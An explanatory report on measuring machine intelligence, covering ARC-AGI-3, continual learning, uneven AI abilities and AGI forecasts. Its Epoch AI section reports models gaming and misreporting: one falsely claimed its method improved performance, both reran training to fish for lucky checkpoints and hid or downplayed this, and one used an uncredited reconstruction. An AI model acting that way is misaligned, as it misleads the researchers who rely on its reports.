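### Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI-3

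François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with more data or write it into a program. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of D/(P + E),

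where D is how far the task goes beyond what the system already knows, P is the relevant prior knowledge and E is the experience the system gets with the task. Suppose two players reach the same level in the same game, starting with 10 units of prior knowledge each. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other 90, the first scores D/20 and the second D/100, so the first is five times as intelligent by this measure.

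Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet devised puzzles that require little prior knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, space and counting. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Most of the definitions in earlier sections leave out learning efficiency.

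Earlier in 2026, results on the test seemed to confirm that AI learned far less efficiently than people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that carried the model's reasoning over from one request to the next.

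The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard one, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's setup kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, these two changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

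ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it wants every company's model tested under the same conditions and believes an AGI should be able to decide what to write down. That is a reasonable way to compare models. The other setup is better for comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next. Even then the conditions aren't exactly equal, because Astra could write out its reasoning at length and the people had no notepad.

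ARC Prize compared learning efficiency by counting moves. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who finished it. This baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

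Astra therefore learns these games with less experience than most people need, which contradicts the idea that AI needs far more practice than people to match their skill at a task. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or more so, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

But this count covers only E, the experience with the new game, and leaves out what Astra learned in training, which belongs in P if it helps with the games. Astra was trained on far more text than any player has read, and probably on many puzzles and programming problems. People also bring prior knowledge, from evolution and from years of handling objects and playing games, and nobody knows how to measure both kinds of prior knowledge on one scale. Astra is the more efficient learner if we count only moves, but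 we can't yet say which is more intelligent by Chollet's full definition.

Astra also doesn't appear to play the way people do. ARC Prize found that it turned the games into a compact algebra of its own, with notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". This works because the games are small and predictable, with fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Learning that lasts

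Astra's weights did not change while it played, so its improved score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a better record of the current game. Continual learning remains a separate problem.

A model could keep learning by adjusting its weights as it works, but a network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights. When gradient descent changes them to fit a new task, it can damage the model's performance on earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training data with the new, but this takes a lot of computation if the model has to learn something every hour. What the model learns also matters, since a conversation may contain mistakes, private information or deliberate attempts to mislead it.

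According to a widely held theory, the brain's hippocampus stores new events quickly and replays them later, especially during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually without losing older knowledge. Mixing old data into a network's training is a crude version of this replay, and some game-playing networks used it a decade ago.

In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT built SEAL, a system in which a language model rewrites a passage as study material and then trains on it. The model learned which kinds of rewriting helped most. When it answered questions about the passages without seeing them again, its accuracy rose from about 33% to 47%. But the method did not solve forgetting, because the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it studied new ones.

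Commercial systems mostly avoid the problem by saving notes, searching old conversations and summarising long ones. That may be enough for remembering an address, but it is a weaker substitute for skills that people improve through practice and can't easily put into words, such as those an experienced negotiator has learned from a hundred meetings.

### How much of the likeness comes from human text

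AI systems have converged with people most clearly in their results. Developers choose tasks that people do and reward the models for doing them well, which is enough to explain this convergence. Similar results are weak evidence of other kinds of resemblance, as the cipher and the sums show.

AI systems behave partly like people, probably in large part because they learn from human text. Models that learn to predict what people write will also learn which arguments people find convincing. The earlier experiment that traced models' biases mainly to the first stage of training supports this explanation. Centaur is a more direct case, because its developers trained it on human choices. But training to predict text also causes mistakes that people don't make, such as decoding a message into a more likely sentence than the correct one. This fits Karpathy's argument that different optimisation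 pressures produce different minds.

Training on human text can't fully explain the similarities in mechanism. Some of the vision networks in the convergence tests learned from pictures without captions but still shared broad categories with language models. Models trained only on text partly reproduce how people perceive colours, and Huh and colleagues found roughly the same arrangement of colours by analysing which ones appear together in pictures. The simplest explanation is that pictures, text and people all reflect the same world.

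Human influence is hard to rule out, however. People chose what the photographs show, and camera makers design cameras to suit human eyes. A network that learned from a bat's echoes might categorize objects quite differently. Huh and colleagues write that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make AI more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

AI systems have come to resemble people least in how they learn. So far, no model that has read only as much as a child hears has picked up a child's grammar, which suggests that human text alone isn't enough to make a system learn as people do. Models learn quickly only after reading more than anyone could in thousands of lifetimes, and what they then learn from a new game still doesn't change their weights.

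## Whether AI passes through a human level on the way to superhuman ability

People often imagine that AI will reach a human level of ability and then rise above it. Bostrom described progress this way in 2014. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes passages in which he describes a machine reaching rough parity with the human baseline, later matching the combined intellect of humanity, and finally going far beyond it.

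The idea that AI passes through a human level only makes sense if a single scale can rank all minds. If intelligence consists of many abilities that develop at different speeds, AI may be far above people at some of them while still below people at others. By the time it catches up on the last one, it will be superhuman at nearly everything else, without ever having been about as capable as a person overall.

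Researchers plot AI progress on single scales. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on more than 40 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

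A line like this can rise smoothly even if the underlying abilities do not improve together. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Three dates for the same machine

The table below gives invented scores for one AI system over three years. A typical person scores 100 on each ability.

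| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 240 | 400 | 600 |
| Programming | 90 | 200 | 400 |
| Writing | 95 | 120 | 180 |
| Running a long project | 50 | 90 | 150 |
| Handling objects | 30 | 60 | 105 |
| Average | 101 | 174 | 287 |
| Abilities at 100 or above | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 60 | 105 |

If human level means matching people on average, the system reaches it in year 1, when it is still worse than a typical person at four out of five abilities. If it means matching people at most abilities, the system reaches it in year 2. If it means scoring at least 100 on every ability, the system reaches it in year 3, and by then its average is nearly three times the human score.

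Definitions of AGI differ in the same way. A 2025 Google DeepMind statement, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, uses a majority rule: AGI is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Hassabis uses a minimum rule, requiring all of the mind's cognitive capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score resembles an average, but each ability can earn at most 10 points, so a system gets 100% only with full marks on every one.

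Each rule also depends on choices unrelated to the machine. If the testers had no mathematics or programming questions hard enough to give a score above 150, the average for year 1 would be 83, and the date would move to year 2. If they split "handling objects" into gripping and walking, and the system was below 100 at both, it would match people at only three of six abilities in year 2, which is not a majority. The minimum rule needs no weights, but one unimportant ability on the list, such as telling wines apart by smell, could delay the date for decades.

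### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think no choice of rule would solve this problem. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any way of weighting them is arbitrary, and every scoring formula has an equally plausible alternative that gives a very different score.

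Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mechanisms. This roughly matches the distinction between resemblance in behaviour and in mechanism. Familiarity comes in degrees, and dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses. But even octopuses have bodies, find food and mate, as we do, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met.

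This affects how to interpret AI's mistakes. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, whereas some critics have concluded from such mistakes that classifiers do not grasp what they are classifying. People also make strange mistakes, such as misjudging the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, and nobody infers from this that they lack general intelligence. The same caution applies to successes, such as a high score on an IQ test.

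The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that exceeds people at some things, falls below ordinary adults at others, and has a much wider range than a chess program. Chatbots are her main example. To make one match a normal person, developers would have to fix its weaknesses and also make it worse at what it does best. Schneider warns that anyone who expects a humanlike machine to arrive before superintelligence may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss her term but have reservations about the word "savant", because many autistic people object to the idea of savant syndrome. A more common word for the same unevenness is "jagged". According to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" in November 2026.

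Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI's architecture differs from ours, but their argument does not establish this. A different architecture is a good reason to expect uneven scores, but even the lowest of them could be above ours. In year 3 of the table, the system is ahead of people at everything, although its profile is still very uneven. Developers also work on the weaknesses that people notice, and models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within months.

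### Crossing the human range

People often argue that AI should pass through the human range on any single ability very quickly. They reason that the brains of the least and most able people are almost identical, so the gap between their abilities must be small.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and likely course of AI, thinks it is a mistake to use the range of human ability to judge how hard it is to design something better. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that share one design. Some barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank, and a mechanic could make one of these fast in an afternoon. Someone who is still inventing the car, and has just reached two miles an hour, can't speed it up so easily. In the same way, a less able person may have the same brain design as a genius, with more harmful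 mutations. If so, the range of human ability depends on how often mutations arise and how strongly natural selection removes them.

AI Impacts later estimated how long AI took to cross the human range on particular tasks, and the times varied widely. Chess programs took about half a century to get from a beginner's level to beating the world champion, and Go programs took around thirty years. Image classifiers took only about three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on a standard set of photographs. Part of the difference arises because practice improves people far more at chess than at labelling pictures. Progress has also sped up. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that models could complete grew from about 40 minutes to about 12 hours between 2024 and 2026.

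Machines overtook the best human players at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, but at the end of 2026 they still could not reliably load a dishwasher. So far, AI seems to have advanced unevenly across tasks rather than reaching a human level at all of them together.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

A machine could also exceed people in different ways. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in 2014.

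A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. If it ran 10,000 times as fast as a person, it would get through a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. The definition requires it to resemble people in results but not in mechanism, though a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware would resemble them in both.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Its members could be people, AI systems or both, and none needs to be humanlike. Developers already combine AI systems on a small scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more AI agents at once. Such a group does best on work its members can divide, and gains little when each step depends on the one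 before.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to humans' advantage over other animals, which cannot acquire human abilities however intensively people train them. Such a system need not resemble people in behaviour, mechanism or learning history, and it would achieve things no person could.

Only the definition of speed superintelligence includes a human level. A collective could become superhuman at tasks it can divide up while remaining poor at the rest. A quality superintelligence might have ideas in one field that no person would have had, long before it could manage an office.

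### Kelly's case against superhuman AI

In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that superhuman AI is a myth because intelligence is made up of many abilities. If it were one quantity, he pointed out, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are weaker than ours. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless idea.

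Kelly also argues that every mind involves trade-offs. Engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will perform each task worse than a mind specialised for it. He expects a great variety of artificial minds, many of which will exceed us in some way, but none that does everything better than we do.

In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered the first argument with an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every professional is better than Felten at all of them, and so is a better centre fielder. We need to weigh abilities against one another only when each side is better at something. Felten accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions, and if it does, he expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after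 another.

A reader of Felten's post objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs, but not what intelligence is made of. Testers could therefore show only that a machine beats people at every ability on a particular list. That would still be meaningful, and alarming if the list covered the abilities needed for most paid work.

The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* discusses the trade-offs that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel had also emphasised. Many of the limits on human intelligence are biological. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a larger brain needs more energy, and much smaller neurons would misfire at random. Evolution also shaped our minds for life in a group, where being likeable can help more than being right. Machines face none of these limits, although they have others, such as the cost of chips and electricity.

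The same post also points to the correlations among people's mental abilities, which would be surprising if improving one ability meant sacrificing another. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because abilities can be correlated across people even if each person faces tradeoffs between them. Rich households spend more than poor ones on both food and housing, although every household has to divide a limited budget between the two. Likewise, some brains may have more resources to divide among abilities.

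The household comparison suggests a better reply to Kelly. Suppose a person has 20 units of capacity for mathematics, and a machine has 1,000 units spread evenly over ten fields, which gives it 100 for mathematics. It would lose to a specialised machine that put all 1,000 into mathematics, as Kelly says, but it would still beat the person. Trade-offs make a general machine worse than a specialised machine of the same size, but not necessarily worse than a person.

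Kelly is more convincing when he argues that intelligence alone can achieve only so much. Working out how cells age requires experiments that take months or years, and thinking faster doesn't shorten them. If half the time on a project goes into thinking and half into waiting for experiments, even instantaneous thought would only double the speed. Mathematics involves little such waiting, so we might expect machines to surpass people there first.

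### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid does slightly better, with

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best anyone could do, and for almost 80 years most mathematicians agreed.

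In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The number of pairs per point is then at least n^0.014, which grows from about 25 for 10^100 points to 10^14 for 10^1000 points.

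Erdős's construction can be understood through the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more unit distances. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew the tools for building such systems, but the link to this geometric problem surprised them. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the paper has no human co-authors, although people ran the model and checked the proof.

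The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics. It did better on this problem than every mathematician who had tried, and Noga Alon of Princeton believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had at least thought about it. The result is superhuman, but it is hard to say which of Bostrom's forms it suggests. The model may have produced an idea of higher quality than people can, or it may have succeeded because it had detailed knowledge of two distant fields and could keep trying connections between them.

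### Epoch AI's test of invention

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently devised. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program gets a low score whether it made a typing error or chose the wrong approach. SDPO also turns the error message into detailed guidance about what to change, without needing a second model as a teacher.

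Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, implement it, run the experiments and improve on a strong existing method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for its method slowing training and excluded improvements from repeated runs. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had.

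Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances at a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, which made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, which suggests that models have trouble making an idea work, not just coming up with one.

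### Why the two results differ

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced a success, whereas Epoch gave two other models a single problem. SDPO is also a selected success, since most training methods that researchers try do not work well enough to publish. Nobody has measured how much of SDPO's gain a typical researcher would achieve with 3,000 hours of processor time, so we cannot conclude that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher.

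Other tests, however, suggest that AI has difficulty with open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had agents spend six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent using the older GPT-5 improved on existing methods in only 1 of 15 attempts. But in that attempt it beat the human researchers' solution, so its weakness was partly unreliability.

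AI is already superhuman at some parts of AI research but often fails at others. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that rewrote a small graphics-chip program used by AlphaFold and made it over 15% better than the best human versions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed at 79% of the tasks its researchers give them for monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the overall success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

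The speed and clarity of feedback probably explain much of this pattern. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed professions whose experts perform well, including chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters, and others whose experts perform badly, including stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. The experts who perform well tend to get quick, clear feedback, which reinforcement learning also needs. A developer can check a proof or time a program automatically and reward the model at once, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

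If this is right, machines will be slowest to improve at the tasks where human experts are also weak. The human level is lower on those tasks, but testers will find it harder to tell when a machine has passed it.

AI can also greatly speed up research before it can do the whole job. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones.

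### What a closing or widening gap would show

Epoch plans to repeat its test. If future models matched several human methods they had never seen, the gap between their abilities in mathematics and AI research would have closed. That would be good evidence that skills learned where feedback is quick carry over to work where feedback is slow, so that general improvements eventually raise every ability. The ladder would still be the wrong picture, because by then the models' mathematics would be far beyond ours. Good's intelligence explosion also depends on this particular gap, since a machine could design a better one without physical skills such as loading a dishwasher. Once AI research no longer needed people, the remaining gaps might close much faster.

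A widening gap between AI's abilities would mean that models kept solving harder mathematical problems without getting better at inventing training methods. Superhuman mathematical ability would then be poor evidence that AI could soon replace AI researchers, and a single index of AI ability would become more misleading every year.

It will not be easy to tell which is happening. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Later models can improve on that by at most two points, so the gap could appear to close only because mathematics scores cannot rise much further. Each new generation of models also learns from the latest research papers, as Astra apparently did with SDPO. To measure the gap fairly, researchers would need unsolved mathematical problems and training methods too recent for the models to have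 read about.

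## How definitions of AGI change the forecasts

In 2026, prominent forecasts for AGI ranged from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters disagreed about how fast AI would improve and partly because they defined AGI differently. AI's abilities are so uneven that it may meet a definition that doesn't require physical skills years before it meets one that does. Two people who expect the same progress in AI can therefore give different dates for AGI.

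### What each date refers to

Legg's forecast is for "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has shortened his forecast from the three to five years he gave earlier in the year.

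Other forecasts combine many people's answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make predictions. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its latest estimates in the post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

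| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI: an agent handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, weaker question, mid-2026 | One system passes a Turing test and a common-sense test, does well at school mathematics and learns an old video game | Median September 2027 |
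| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, stronger question, mid-2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on tests of knowledge and programming | Median November 2030 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
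| AI experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Legg's forecast for AGI is earlier than Hassabis's only because he sets a lower bar. In the interview that The Decoder covered, Legg expected "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI, and he defines full AGI much as Hassabis defines AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033. So Hassabis expects the same milestone a few years earlier than Legg does, unless Legg now expects a shorter gap between minimal and full AGI.

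Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be very strong evidence of scientific originality, but it would not show that the system had every other human ability. Failure would be hard to interpret because the system might have had too little training data. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from.

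The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter than "human-level" suggests. The AI must be commercially available and beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed, which could be later than when it first exists.

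The dates of 2047 and 2050 are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The panel's conditional figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating between them puts an even overall chance in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of many experts as one person's forecast.

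On Metaculus, the details of the wording matter even more. The weaker question, in an early version entitled Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has four requirements:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest.
- Score at least 90% on sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy.
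- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

A single system must do all four and be integrated enough to explain its reasoning or report on its progress. Language models have been good at school mathematics for some time, so the date probably depends largely on whether anyone demonstrates all four abilities in one system.

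The stronger question also requires a robot that can assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, according to the criteria reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A third Metaculus question asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will appear, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general AI". Different people answered the different questions, and medians can't strictly be added. Still, many forecasters may well expect superintelligence before anyone demonstrates that a machine can assemble the model car.

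### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about full automation of labor, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both cases they told respondents to consider when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted.

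| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The researchers expected machines that can do every task 69 years sooner than machines that can do every occupation. Yet an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, "every task" is the harder condition, since it includes tasks that nobody does for a living.

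Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only if the question mentioned occupations, or may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, despite being told not to. Only respondents to the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

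Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

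The survey also asked about individual tasks, and some of those forecasts already look badly wrong. The researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but less than ten years to fold laundry. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In the robot tests later that year, none of the nine language models put any laundry into the washing machine. This is another example of Moravec's paradox, which the AI researchers failed to anticipate. An average over all tasks or all jobs hides such mistakes, because a forecaster can predict success far too late in mathematics and too early in housework, yet still give a plausible date for all tasks together.

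### Forecasting from the brain

Another way to forecast when AGI will arrive is to estimate how much computation the human brain does and predict when developers will be able to afford that much. This method treats the brain as a measure of the resources that intelligence requires.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated the brain's computation in several ways, measuring it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. One method starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and Carlsmith assumed that reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP a second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

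Another method starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be necessary. He stressed that this concerns only hardware; a fast enough computer would still need the right software.

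Ajeya Cotra, also then at Open Philanthropy, built on this in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a claim about effects and not only about ability. Her method works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate the computation needed to run the model. Cotra's central guess was 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, ten times her figure for the brain, because engineers might be less efficient than evolution.
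2. Estimate the computation needed to train it. Cotra used six anchors. The lowest is what one brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years). The highest is what all nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Another uses the size of the human genome, and three extrapolate from how neural networks learn.
3. Reduce the requirement over time, since better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computation.
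4. Estimate how much computation developers will be able to buy each year, from the price of chips and the money available.
5. Give each anchor a probability and work out how likely it is that the training run is affordable by each date.

The three neural-network anchors differ in how much experience a model needs before its performance can be judged. Next-word predictions can be scored almost immediately, but judging how well a model runs a company might take a year.

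Here is a simplified calculation with figures rounded to be close to Cotra's. Suppose that training takes 10¹⁴ attempts, each lasting 1,000 seconds. With the algorithms of 2020, this requires

10¹⁴ × 10³ × 10¹⁶ = 10³³ FLOP.

Suppose also that better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years from 2020. By 2040 they have halved it eight times, to about 3.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and if the price of compute also halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ in 2040. If the largest training budget is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches about $180 billion in 2040, which buys 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The training run therefore first becomes affordable in 2040.

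If each attempt lasts one second instead of 1,000, the date moves to about 2032. Nobody knew which figure was right, so Cotra spread her probabilities over all the anchors. Her median for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because her view of the evidence had changed and partly because she was using a less demanding definition. AI that could automate AI research might be enough, since it could soon develop whatever else was missing.

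Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, rejected forecasts based on the brain's computing power in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec had reasoned this way in 1988 and expected computers to match the brain's computing power by about 2010. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy differently from brains, and he saw no reason to expect them to use computation in the same way as brains. The amount they need depends on algorithms that nobody has yet found.

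Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the method was still useful for setting a rough upper limit. He argued that if developers could afford to repeat even a very wasteful version of what nature did, it would be surprising if they still couldn't make transformative AI. This is a reasonable defence, but an upper limit is much less informative than a median.

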